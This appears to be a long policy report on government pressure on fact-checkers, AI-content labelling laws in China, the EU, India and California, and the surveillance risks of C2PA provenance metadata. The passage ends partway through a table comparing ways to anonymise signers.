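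Courts have treated targets differently. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions against NewsGuard because the company had not shown irreparable harm, and she did not decide whether the actions were retaliatory. NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued on 6 October 2026 that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The appeal judges also asked him what harm the FTC had caused, Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported.

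Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, had more success challenging a similar FTC demand. It had reported that advertisements on X were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. Another judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the demand and wrote that government retaliation for public debate "should alarm all Americans", according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. The FTC dropped that demand too. Media Matters ended its lawsuit in May 2026 after the FTC confirmed that the group was not currently under investigation, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reported.

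### What fact-checkers reported in June 2026

More than 300 people attended GlobalFact, the fact-checkers' annual conference, in Vilnius in June 2026. Its organiser, the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), had surveyed more than 100 fact-checkers, and three-quarters described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Nearly half had lost revenue, and more than a third had cut staff in the previous year, according to Jacobson's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (2026).

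The number of fact-checking outlets has fallen much less. Researchers at Duke University counted 437 active outlets in mid-2026, 27 fewer than at the peak in 2024 but more than the 419 in 2020. In 2025, 30 closed and 10 opened. An outlet that has dismissed half its staff still counts as one, so the survey is probably a better measure of how much checking gets done.

Neither set of figures shows how much of the damage governments caused. Jacobson considers Meta's decision to end its American programme a likely factor in the closures, and IFCN director Angie Drobnic Holan also blamed AI-generated summaries for hurting fact-checkers' business. Political pressure may have influenced Meta, which dropped the programme two weeks before President Trump took office, but the timing alone does not prove it. Many fact-checkers abroad still rely on Meta's money, so ending that funding too could close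 more outlets than most governments could.

Some fact-checkers want to replace grants with paying customers. Peter Erdelyi, a media executive in Budapest, suggested monitoring misinformation for insurers or writing guides for pharmacists. Commercial income would make fact-checkers less dependent on public money, but governments can still restrict their customers, as the FTC did with businesses that bought NewsGuard's work.

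### Russia's Global Fact-Checking Network

Russia has instead set up an organisation that resembles the one it criticises. Its foreign ministry unveiled the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN) in April 2025. The name differs by one word from that of the IFCN, which the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, founded in 2015. The GFCN's founders are the state news agency TASS and ANO Dialog, a non-profit with close ties to the Kremlin. The EU sanctioned Dialog in 2023 for spreading disinformation, including through a website called War on Fakes, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). The United States sanctioned Dialog in 2024.

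Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova presented the network as a response to Western disinformation and "biased pseudo-fact-checking". Officials in Washington also accuse fact-checkers of bias. Western fact-checkers make mistakes, and some have taken government money. Ferguson cited congressional findings that a State Department office had funded NewsGuard. A second network could be useful if it checked Western claims carefully, regardless of who proposed it.

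The two networks differ in how they establish that their members are independent. The IFCN certifies organisations that have a record of publishing fact-checks, disclose their funding and explain their methods. An outside assessor reviews applicants' work before the IFCN admits them, and members must renew their certification. State-funded organisations can qualify if they show editorial independence. AFP, which receives money from the French state, is a member.

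The GFCN's founders could not easily pass that test. TASS belongs to the Russian state, and since 2022 Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the army. A fact-checker in Moscow who contradicted the defence ministry about a missile strike would risk arrest. Holan told DW that fact-checkers must be free to publish findings that contradict their government. The GFCN's contributors include Tim Anderson, who has called the massacre of Ukrainian civilians in Bucha a "scam".

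DW checked several of the network's articles. One cited the EU's 2024 Eurobarometer survey when it reported that only 22% of Romanians supported aid to refugees and only 13% supported Ukraine's candidacy for EU membership, but the survey found much higher support. Another accused the Soros family of secretly organising protests against President Trump in April 2025. Its evidence was that two of the groups involved had received grants from the Soros-backed Open Society Foundations, but those grants were for general work and both groups had dozens of other funders. A third article, about whether ChatGPT was prone to Russian propaganda, mostly defended TASS.

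The state-funded broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) is not a neutral party, and Russia closed DW's Moscow office in 2022. A few articles chosen by a critic also cannot show how often the network is wrong. But anyone can look up the Eurobarometer figures, and the threat of prison would remain even if every article were accurate.

The GFCN can be useful to Russia even with few readers. An official can cite one of its articles as a "fact-check", and a reader abroad who sees two similarly named networks publish opposite verdicts may decide that fact-checking is just politics. That would discredit the IFCN without any interference in its work.

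### India's Fact Check Unit

India tried to make its government the official checker of claims about itself. In April 2023, its technology ministry changed the rules for online platforms. Platforms would have to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that an official fact-check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading", according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*.

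The unit's power would have come from a threat to platforms' legal protection. Indian law gives platforms "safe harbour", which generally shields them from liability for what their users post. A platform that ignored the unit could lose this protection, as Indian Masterminds explained. Suppose someone posted figures suggesting that a ministry had undercounted flood deaths, and the unit called them misleading. The platform could pay to defend the post in court, or remove it at almost no cost. Most platforms would probably remove it, and the person who wrote it might never get a hearing.

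The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the rule at the Bombay High Court. Two judges disagreed in January 2024, so the case went to a third. On 20 March, before he ruled, the government designated a unit in its Press Information Bureau to do the checking. The Supreme Court halted the unit the next day, according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns* (2024). The third judge opposed the rule that September, and the High Court struck it down.

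The majority reasoned that India's constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, and that falsehood alone is not among them. It also found that "fake, false or misleading" was not clearly defined, so neither users nor platforms could tell what the rule covered. It further objected that the rule made the government the judge in its own case, and that it applied to online posts when no equivalent rule applied to the same words in a printed newspaper. The judge who would have upheld the rule thought it unfair to assume that the unit would be biased merely because the government appointed its members.

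The government has appealed. Bawa's *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge To Bombay HC* (2026) reports that on 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the High Court's judgment in the meantime. According to Moneylife's *Fact Check Unit Row* (2026), the Association of Indian Magazines, one of the challengers, takes this to mean that the government cannot put the rule into effect while the case continues.

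At the hearing, the government said it did not want to curb satire or criticism. Asked who would decide what was fake, it replied that "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire. A government often has the best information about its own work, but it can quickly correct a false rumour about, say, a change to pensions without the rule. The Press Information Bureau has published its own fact-checks since 2019, and readers and platforms are free to ignore them.

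### Singapore's correction orders

Singapore's law on online falsehoods, in force since October 2019, lets any minister order a correction if they conclude that someone has published a false statement of fact in Singapore and that acting is in the public interest. The public interest includes preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. The person who published the statement must add a notice saying it is false, usually with a link to the government's account. An individual who refuses faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Ministers can also order platforms to show the notice, or order people to take the statement down.

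The government's main defence is that a correction adds information. The original post normally stays online, so readers can compare it with the correction and decide for themselves. The law covers statements of fact, not opinions. Anyone who receives an order can ask the minister to cancel it and then appeal to the High Court, where the government has kept fees low. In 2021, Singapore's highest court upheld the law and set aside only part of one of the orders before it.

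Requiring a notice is milder than the removals that India's rule would have encouraged. But the minister decides before a court does, often in a dispute about the minister's own department, and the notice has to stay up during the appeal. An order issued just before an election can therefore influence voters before a judge reviews it. Singapore transfers the power from ministers to senior civil servants during election campaigns, which reduces the conflict of interest, though these officials work for the same ministries.

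Ministers had used the law more than 50 times by mid-2020. Many orders dealt with false rumours about the pandemic, where a quick official correction is easiest to justify. But the first few all went to opposition politicians, an opposition party or a government critic. The government called this a coincidence. The number of orders is not enough to tell whether it was, because that depends on whether ministers ignored similar errors by their supporters.

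When Singapore ordered Facebook to correct a post in November 2019, the company complied without endorsing the government's judgement. Facebook told users in a notice that it was legally required to report what the government said about the post. Readers could see that the judgement was the government's and that Facebook had not verified it.

### Which methods would work against provenance systems?

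Governments could use most of these methods against signed media without controlling any of the technology. The examples that follow are inferences, and no government is publicly known to have used the methods this way.

Engineers at companies in many countries write C2PA's rules, and the December cable's categories of "compliance" and "trust and safety" could describe the employees who decide how a platform labels AI-generated images. Refusing them visas could affect who attends the meetings where C2PA decides what its next version should require, but it would not invalidate any signatures.

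Restrictions on advertising money could also affect lists of publishers. The FTC's settlement bars three large advertising groups from deciding on their own initiative to favour publishers for following journalistic standards. This might cover the Journalism Trust Initiative's certificates, but probably not IPTC's list, which only confirms publishers' identities. Publicis, one of the three groups, sits on C2PA's steering committee. If the committee's members, several of which compete with each other, agreed to show unsigned pictures to fewer people, the FTC could investigate them for a boycott as well. It might have a good case, since small publishers that couldn't afford to sign their pictures would lose readers.

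A government would need some technology to imitate C2PA, but not C2PA's cooperation. The standard is open, so a ministry could release a validator with its own trust list and an official-sounding name. C2PA's parent foundation could object if the ministry misused its trademarks, but it would probably have little success in that country's courts. Signatures could help expose a forged IFCN statement, but they wouldn't stop the GFCN from validly signing articles under its own name.

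A government needs power over platforms to impose an official verdict. A minister with Singapore's powers could attach a correction to the protest photograph while its signature remained Trusted. The two labels would not contradict each other, because the signature concerns the file and the correction would concern the claim in the caption. Many viewers would probably pay more attention to the correction, which would be in ordinary language and tell them what to believe.

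A government needs control over a certificate authority, a camera maker or the software people use only if it wants to change the result of the signature check itself. Companies abroad can refuse to help, as browser makers did when they blocked Kazakhstan's certificate. Fact-checkers had no comparable way to block the US visa policy, and Boasberg's order came about seven months after the December cable.

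## What do labelling laws let governments control?

A government can also change what people see beside a video by passing a labelling law. China, the European Union, India and California all require AI companies to mark what their tools make. The laws rely on similar technology but differ in how platforms must treat unmarked footage, which includes most genuine phone videos of police violence.

The table shows the main rules and dates as of early December 2026.

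| | China | European Union | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026. Older AI systems had until 2 December to add marks | 20 February 2026 | 2 August 2026, delayed from 1 January. Platforms follow in January 2027 and cameras in January 2028 |
| **Who must mark** | Public AI services. Users must declare AI content they post | AI providers. Professional users must visibly label deepfakes | Services that can create realistic synthetic audio, images or video | AI providers with over 1 million monthly users |
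| **Hidden data** | AI status, AI company, platform, and a content number from each | AI status, signed and time-stamped, plus a watermark (under a voluntary code) | A unique identifier and the service used | Provider, system and version, time, and a unique identifier |
| **Names the user?** | No, but companies must log some users | No | No, but companies may reveal a user to a victim | No |
| **Who can read it** | Anyone with the file | Generally the public, with unlimited free checks for police, regulators, media and others | Not specified | The public, through a free tool |
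| **Unmarked uploads** | Platforms must label them "suspected" if they detect traces of AI | No duty under the AI Act | Large platforms must ask the uploader and check the answer | No duty to label them |
| **Who punishes** | Internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of turnover | No dedicated regulator. Platforms can lose legal immunity | State and local government lawyers, through the courts. $5,000 per violation |

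### What the marks contain

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the main Chinese text, *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with the police ministry and two other agencies. AI services must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, where content could mislead people, add a visible or audible one. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the details, which Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates. Text on an image must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side. An audio label can be a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

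The hidden label is a short text string named "AIGC". One field records whether AI made the content (1), may have made it (2) or is suspected of having made it (3). There is no value for genuine content, so the label can only be used to cast doubt on a video's authenticity. Other fields name the company that generated the content and the platform that distributed it, and each adds its own unique number.

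China's standard doesn't require anyone to sign this label. It reserves space for security data, but using that space is optional. Someone with ordinary metadata software could add a label to a genuine video, and a platform that read the file would have to tell viewers that AI had made the video. The Measures forbid forging labels, but a platform would have no reliable way to tell who had added an unsigned one.

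The EU's system relies much more on signatures. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make their output detectable by machine, but doesn't specify how. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires companies that sign it to mark most images, audio and video with both a watermark and signed metadata recording whether AI made or altered the content. Including the company's name is optional.

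IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's requirement for signed metadata, so the signature will often reveal the company or its product anyway. The EU has steered AI companies towards a standard governed mostly by American companies, although the metadata requirement doesn't specify a trust list.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, but companies have good reasons to sign it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, approved it in July 2026 as an adequate way to comply with the law. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), companies that don't sign may face more requests for information, and regulators may reduce a signatory's fine.

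India's technology ministry amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026 and gave companies ten days to comply. The amendments cover synthetic audio, images and video that people could mistake for a real person or event. A service that creates such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata that identifies the service. The ministry dropped a draft requirement that visible labels cover at least 10% of the picture.

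California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. AI companies must offer users a visible label and always embed a hidden one. A second law, AB 853, postponed these duties by seven months and added others for platforms and camera makers. Cameras and phones made for sale in California from 2028 must offer to record the manufacturer, device and time in each picture, and must record them by default where technically feasible. California is the only one of the four to extend its marking rules to genuine footage.

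None of the laws requires the mark to name the user. But China, India and California all require a unique identifier, and a company that stored it alongside a customer's account could trace the content to that person. California's law addresses this risk by barring detection tools from displaying provenance data that someone could reasonably link to a particular user.

China's rules make it easier to trace people who obtain unlabelled AI content. A user can ask an AI company for a copy without a visible label, but the company must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. In India, AI services must warn users that if they create unlawful synthetic content, the company could disclose their identity to a victim. Disclosure could help someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video, but the same kind of record could also expose an anonymous source.

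### Who can run the checks?

The Chinese label is plain text, so people can read it without special access. Reading a watermark requires a matching detector, which someone has to supply. Under the EU code, companies must offer the public a free detector if the public may see their content. Very small providers can charge heavy users, but never regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. The police and a newspaper can therefore run the same test on the protest photograph.

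The code also limits what companies can learn from these checks. They must delete the submitted file immediately and can keep only minimal records to prevent abuse. Without this rule, companies could keep a record of which newspapers were investigating which pictures. Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector in turn, but by 2 February 2027, signatories must provide a common way to identify the right one.

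One provision could leave a government agency as the only body able to check some older content. A company that closes its detector without a replacement, for example because it goes out of business, must give the detector to the authorities that enforce the AI Act. The code doesn't require those authorities to offer it to the public. There may be good security reasons for that, but a newspaper would then have to take the agency's word on whether the watermark was present.

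California also requires large AI companies to provide a free public detector. India's rules require the metadata but don't specify who must be able to read it.

### The same video in four jurisdictions

Suppose a bystander at the demonstration films the police officers on an ordinary phone. Her video is genuine and has no provenance data. She didn't use AI, so she correctly uploads it to a large platform without an AI label.

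In China, the platform checks the video for a hidden label and finds none. If it detects what it considers traces of AI, it must add a prominent notice that the video is suspected of being AI-generated and record this in the metadata. People who download and share the video could then pass on the label too. The Measures don't set a threshold for suspicion or give the bystander a way to appeal, though they do prohibit harming people through improper labelling.

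A signature might not help her much. Even if she had used a camera that supports C2PA, writing the Chinese label into the file would normally break the match with the signed hash.

**India.** A platform with more than 5 million registered users in India must ask the uploader whether her video is synthetic and use technical measures to check her answer. If the check wrongly identifies a genuine video as synthetic, the video gets an AI label. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its legal immunity, the same threat that gave India's Fact Check Unit its force. Mislabelling a genuine video carries less legal risk, so platforms have an incentive to err towards labelling.

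Officials can also notify the platform that the video is unlawful, perhaps because it threatens public order, without waiting for the software. The February 2026 rules cut the deadline for removal from 36 hours to three, so if the notice came in the evening, the video could be gone before a newspaper had contacted the bystander.

In the EU, nobody has a duty to label the video. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that a platform that only distributes other people's content isn't responsible for labelling it under Article 50 of the AI Act. The Commission encourages platforms to keep existing marks and help people detect AI content. A platform could therefore choose to run an AI detector and mislabel the video, but the Act wouldn't require it to do either.

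If a platform removes or demotes a video, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to explain why and, if it is a larger platform, to offer a way to complain. A label alone may not trigger those protections. National authorities can still order platforms to act against content that breaks other laws.

In **California**, the platform has no duties under the Act until January 2027. After that, large platforms must look for standard provenance data, tell users when it shows that AI or a camera made the content, and avoid knowingly removing it. The bystander's video has no such data, so the platform has nothing to display and doesn't have to guess its origin. From 2028, though, California's camera rule could add to the distrust of unsigned media that Young and colleagues expect.

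### Regulators, removal powers and courts

Reading a file's metadata and showing a label takes the same software in Beijing and Los Angeles. A government's other powers determine what it can do with a law requiring this labelling.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) enforces the country's labelling rules and can also order platforms to remove posts under other laws. It is an office of the Communist Party as well as a state regulator, and it shares enforcement with the police. The labelling rules also direct companies to share more labelling information to help fight crime. People can sue Chinese agencies, but the courts are under the Party's leadership and would be unlikely to overrule the CAC over footage that embarrassed the police. The CAC could privately tell platforms to treat protest videos as suspect, and viewers would see only an ordinary technical label. There is no public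 evidence that it has done this.

California's attorney general is elected and could also have political reasons to pursue a company. But the attorney general has to sue, and the Act provides no power to remove a video or declare it fake. A single violation that continued for a year could cost about $1.8 million, which is little for a large platform. In August 2025, a federal judge also struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with platforms' federal immunity and the other because it violated free speech.

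India has independent courts, but its deadlines favour the government. The technology ministry writes the rules, and officials can demand a removal before a judge has considered it. Since November 2025, removal notices have had to come from senior officials and give reasons, which makes careless orders less likely. In September 2025, the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, the government portal for sending these notices, and X appealed. Even if a court eventually restored the bystander's video, it would have been missing while people were arguing about the demonstration.

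The EU divides enforcement between national authorities, which the AI Act requires to be independent, and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Their powers mainly concern AI companies and professional users, so even a national authority full of government loyalists could not use Article 50 against the bystander. It might have more success against a newspaper that used AI to sharpen her video, if it decided that the result was an unlabelled deepfake. The maximum fine for a small company is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, so a newspaper with €2 million in turnover could be fined up to €60,000. The newspaper could challenge the fine in court, but the legal costs alone might discourage it from using similar footage again.

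### Can governments leave out the mark?

Article 50 applies to public authorities as well as companies, and the Commission's guidelines specifically mention in-house systems. But AI systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes don't have to mark their output, and police who use them don't have to label deepfakes. These exemptions could cover an undercover operation against fraudsters. It's less clear that they would cover a fake video of demonstrators attacking officers, though a police force might claim the video was part of an investigation. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

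The other three laws focus on services that the public uses. China's standard defines an AI provider as someone who offers a service to the public, India's rules apply to intermediaries, and California's apply only to systems with more than a million monthly users. A ministry that built an image generator for its own staff would probably not have to mark the output under any of these laws. Chinese users must declare AI content when they post it, but it would be up to other state agencies to punish a ministry that broke this rule.

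Labelling laws could give governments an unintended advantage. If most commercial AI tools add marks, people may start to treat a missing mark as a sign that a picture is real. An unmarked fake from a government's private generator would then look more credible than a marked one from a popular app.

### Enforcement so far

China has the longest record. In April 2025, before its labelling rules took effect, the CAC began a three-month national campaign against AI misuse, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). In June, the CAC announced that the campaign's first stage had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items. When the rules took effect in September, AI companies including DeepSeek and Zhipu, along with the video platform Douyin, introduced notices, watermarks or detection tools. Zhipu's chatbot adds a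 disclaimer to text that users copy.

In February 2026, the CAC announced a further crackdown on unlabelled AI content. It had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. The removals show that the CAC treats a missing label as a reason to remove content as well as to correct it. The figures don't show how much of this material was fraudulent, how much was political, or whether any of it was genuine.

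There is less to report in the EU because the last grace period ended only on 2 December 2026, when the marking requirement began to also apply to AI systems already on the market (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). No fine under Article 50 is publicly known. The law doesn't require anyone to retroactively mark AI images from before August, so many unmarked ones will remain in circulation.

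The list of companies that have signed the code is the best early evidence of European compliance. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, of which 103 had signed the part about marking and detection. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon and TikTok, which sit on C2PA's steering committee, had not signed, and neither had xAI. These four companies may still comply with the law in other ways.

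California's first duties took effect only four months ago, and no case under them is publicly known. In India, the effects may be hard to measure even when the rules work as intended, because a platform that removes a video to protect its immunity leaves no fine or court judgment for outsiders to count.

### Fraud, impersonation and the case for labels

Governments adopt labelling laws with real problems in mind. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports that videos imitating the voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views in China. Some had him complaining about traffic jams and holiday schedules, and others contained vulgar insults. *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled*, an article in the state-run Global Times, also cites fraud and academic dishonesty.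 Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* quotes a CAC official who argued that fabricated AI content had become "a common global challenge".

Democratic governments give similar reasons. The Commission's guidelines refer to impersonation, fraud and harm to democratic processes. When India's ministry published its draft rules in October 2025, it warned that deepfakes could damage reputations, influence elections and help criminals steal money.

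Labels probably help most with content like the Lei Jun videos. Many people who make such clips use popular apps and don't try hard to hide how they made them, so automatic marks would let platforms warn viewers. Professional fraudsters can use software that adds no mark, or remove the mark afterwards, which EFF has argued is a reason not to rely on watermarks to stop disinformation. Labelling laws could still make deception harder, but they are least effective against these fraudsters, who have the most to gain from it.

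Rights groups have also objected to what the marks might reveal. In comments on a draft of the EU code, WITNESS (2026) argued that provenance records should contain personal data only when it was strictly necessary or the user had chosen to include it. It also wanted companies to be able to remove personal information if the person concerned asked. The final code comes close to the first request, and encourages companies to store any personal data separately from the AI label. Under the code, however, companies are generally expected to preserve existing metadata, and no exception explicitly covers removing personal information. Data protection law may still give people the right to have it removed.

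The strongest objection to India's rules is that they require platforms to act too quickly. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that a three-hour deadline would leave no time for meaningful human review and push platforms to remove too much. The government can answer that a fake sexual video can do most of its harm within a few hours, and the rules give platforms two hours to remove intimate images after a complaint. That is a good reason for urgency when a victim asks for help, but a much weaker one when officials complain about a video of their own police, because a wrongful removal would then protect the people who asked for it.

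## Can provenance data expose sources and dissidents?

Content Credentials could help police find out who took a protest photograph, even if the photographer never typed their name into the camera. There is no public record of a government identifying anyone this way. But the standard already lets cameras and programs collect most of the data that police would need, and the best methods for hiding it aren't ready for general use.

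### What could identify the photographer?

The most direct risk comes from an identity assertion, a signed statement like the one the newspaper adds with its publisher certificate. Individuals can add one through an "identity claims aggregator", which Kaye and Dixon describe in their study of C2PA for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. The aggregator collects evidence of a person's identity from sources such as social media sites and ID-checking companies, verifies it, and creates a credential for a single file. The evidence can include a driving licence. If the aggregator kept a copy, police might be able to use it to trace a photographer whose credential showed only a pseudonymous social media account.

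A certificate can link pictures without naming anyone. If a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone can tell that a protest photograph and the wedding pictures on the photographer's business website came from the same camera.

Location and time data reveal more in bulk. One set of GPS coordinates places a camera at a demonstration that thousands of people attended, but several months of coordinates and timestamps might show where its owner lives and works.

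The edit history can also endanger people in the picture. Manifests can contain thumbnails, so if a photo editor blurs a demonstrator's face, a thumbnail of the original may still show it. C2PA also lets programs record the prompt that someone gave to an AI tool.

Readers don't usually see all the provenance data in a file. Kaye and Dixon point out that website labels show only a summary, while any compatible system that handles the file can read all the unredacted data.

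### Records on other companies' servers

Signing can leave records on outside servers, even when the file contains no names. A camera or program usually has to go online for a time-stamp, and C2PA also recommends asking the certificate authority whether the signing certificate is still valid and storing the answer in the manifest. The servers that handle these requests can log the time and the device's internet address. If police had the signed original, they could ask the time-stamping service which address had requested the time-stamp, then ask an internet provider who was using that address. This would work only if the service and the provider had both kept logs and the police could get them.

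C2PA lets someone add the time-stamp later, provided the certificate hasn't expired. The photographer could therefore sign offline and let the newspaper request the time-stamp from its own office. Her address would stay out of the log, but the time-stamp would prove only that the picture existed by the time the newspaper received it.

People who check a picture can leave records too, if their validator fetches a manifest or a certificate's status from a server. DigiNotar's logs helped investigators locate the victims of the 2011 attack. A hostile government could use similar logs to find people who had checked a banned video.

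### The WITNESS scenarios

In July 2026, WITNESS published a study of these risks, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. According to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, the study uses seven "adversarial scenarios" and draws on a separate technical research paper. Each scenario shows how someone could use provenance technology against a person or organisation. The people and events are invented, although WITNESS's library page calls them "real-world scenarios".

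Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one about a documentary maker:

1. She installs production software that supports C2PA because her international distributors require it. The setup screen asks for her name, email address and country, and she fills them in.
2. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, using an identity assertion. She could switch this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it, and its wording assumes that she knows the C2PA specifications.
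3. In the last weeks of production, she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition.
4. She decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, and exports it without checking the Content Credentials.
5. The file arrives with her name in it. If the organisation published it unchanged, the managers could read her name with a free validator.

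She never used AI, and nobody hacked anything. The software company made a poor choice of default, and she didn't notice.

The closest real product, the video editing program Adobe Premiere, works differently. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* describes a demonstration of Premiere, which lets users add their identity to a file. Premiere also packages the credentials from all the source files into the exported video, so a filmmaker who left out her name could still pass on data from her camera.

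In another scenario, a human rights organisation keeps its name off footage of war crimes to protect its staff, but signs the footage with the same tool it uses for videos it publishes elsewhere under its own name. A government searches an index of manifests, finds the same tool signature on both, and combines this with what it knows about where the organisation works. So few people in the region use the tool that the government can identify the organisation from the match.

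In another scenario, a government uses provenance requirements in an "anti-disinformation" law to trace a reporter. *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026) mentions a case in which someone is refused a job because they checked content that the government considered ideologically unsuitable.

Invented cases can't show how often sources or dissidents would be exposed, but they are useful because readers can test each step. None of these cases requires anyone to break the cryptography.

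WITNESS supports provenance technology, which it calls "increasingly necessary". It mainly recommends building governance, accountability and human rights safeguards into the system while it is still taking shape, because it thinks technical standards alone can't prevent abuse. It also criticises the specifications for not requiring software to tell people when signing or checking a file contacts an outside server, or to let them refuse.

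### Has it happened yet?

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence of safety. Few people sign their pictures, many platforms remove the data, and police don't always reveal how they found someone. The Committee to Protect Journalists reports that experts have similar trouble confirming when someone has used commercial data to target journalists. Kaye and Dixon quote an election specialist who tested C2PA on an observation mission and warned that wider adoption would increase "the threat of persecution through metadata".

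Older kinds of data, such as photo metadata and computer logs, have exposed people. In 2012, the magazine *Vice* published a phone photograph of John McAfee, a software entrepreneur hiding from the police in Belize, and the photograph's GPS data showed that he was in Guatemala. In 2017, the US government used its own computer records to identify Reality Winner, who had leaked a classified report to *The Intercept*. According to an FBI affidavit, six people had printed the report, and only Winner had used her work computer to email the news site. Content Credentials could give investigators both location data inside the file and logs outside it.

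### C2PA's reply: optional identity and redaction

C2PA replies that nobody has to include their name. Since January 2024, it has left people's identities out of its core standard, and it refers anyone who wants to add them to the same CAWG specifications that publishers use. C2PA (2024) adds that its system requires no sensitive information. It recommends that software ask for creators' consent, for example by showing them a preview of the data before signing it.

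A preview would probably have saved the documentary maker, but companies can ignore the recommendation. C2PA's description of its conformance program doesn't mention the privacy guidance.

People also have less choice about identifying themselves when someone else demands it. The documentary maker's distributors required credentials. A government could go beyond laws that require AI content to be marked and make journalists register before they sign anything. WITNESS notes that such a registration rule would need no change to the standard.

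C2PA's second safeguard is redaction, which removes an assertion from an earlier manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Redaction* explains how this works. If the photo editor wants to remove the location from the protest photograph, her software overwrites the camera's location assertion with zeros and lists the removal in a new manifest with a reason, such as that the assertion contained personal information. The camera's signature still verifies because it covers a list of hashes that doesn't change. A validator can tell that someone removed the assertion deliberately.

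The method has several limits:

- A manifest can't redact its own assertions. The photographer would have to run the file through a second program before sending it, or trust the newsroom to remove the location.
- Nobody can redact the record of actions or the hashes that tie the manifest to the file.
- The notice of redaction stays in the file and can reveal what kind of information is missing.
- Redaction doesn't affect other copies. A watermark could lead back to a stored manifest that still contains the location.

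The remaining hash could also help someone guess the missing data. If police knew the format and the other details in the assertion, they could try every plausible location until one produced the same hash. A camera can prevent this by adding random data to the assertion before hashing it.

In July 2026, IPTC warned that many tools did not yet support redaction well. It therefore advises publishers to strip all the earlier data instead, even though that also removes the camera's signature.

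### Paquin's four ways to hide a signer

Better cryptography could avoid some of this trade-off. *Privacy for C2PA signers*, a March 2026 post by Paquin, compares four methods that range from a pseudonym to near-complete anonymity. Paquin, who works at Microsoft, has built prototypes of the two strongest.

A photographer makes and signs **a pseudonymous certificate** herself. It shows that the same person signed all her pictures, but doesn't name her. This suits an artist like Banksy, who wants a recognisable identity without giving a legal name, but it suits a news photographer less well because no certificate authority vouches for her. Validators would report her pictures as Valid but not Trusted.

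Using a new certificate for each picture, as Google's Pixel 10 does, prevents the public from using certificates to match a protest photograph to the same person's wedding pictures. The certificate authority can still recognise every certificate it issued. Whether it can trace one to a person depends on what else it recorded.

**Unlinkable signatures** let someone prove that they belong to a group without revealing which member they are. The leading candidate is a method called BBS. Suppose the news agency AFP gives each of its photographers a credential:

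σ = Sign(AFP's private key, [name, employer, role])

The photographer keeps σ secret. For each picture, she computes a proof that she has a valid σ listing AFP as her employer, and ties the proof to the picture's hash. Every proof contains new random values, so even AFP can't tell which photographer made it or whether two proofs came from the same person. C2PA's current standard doesn't support BBS.

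**Zero-knowledge proofs** work with the certificates that cameras already use. The photographer signs the picture normally, and software then replaces the signature with a proof that a valid one exists. A validator can confirm that the picture is unchanged, that the certificate was valid when the software made the proof, and that a trusted CA issued it. The validator can't see the certificate's serial number or public key, and the proof can also hide which trusted CA issued the certificate. The original signature follows the current standard, but today's validators can't read the anonymised version.

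Paquin compares what verifiers and issuers can link. The table treats the newsroom and the public separately. It also adds what a court could obtain, inferred from how each method works.

| Method | Public | Newsroom | CA or other issuer | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous certificate | Can link her pictures but not name her | The same, unless she introduces herself | No issuer is involved | Nothing from a CA, but the key on a seized device would link her to every picture |
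| One-use certificates | Can't link her pictures | The same | Can recognise each certificate | Any records the CA kept |
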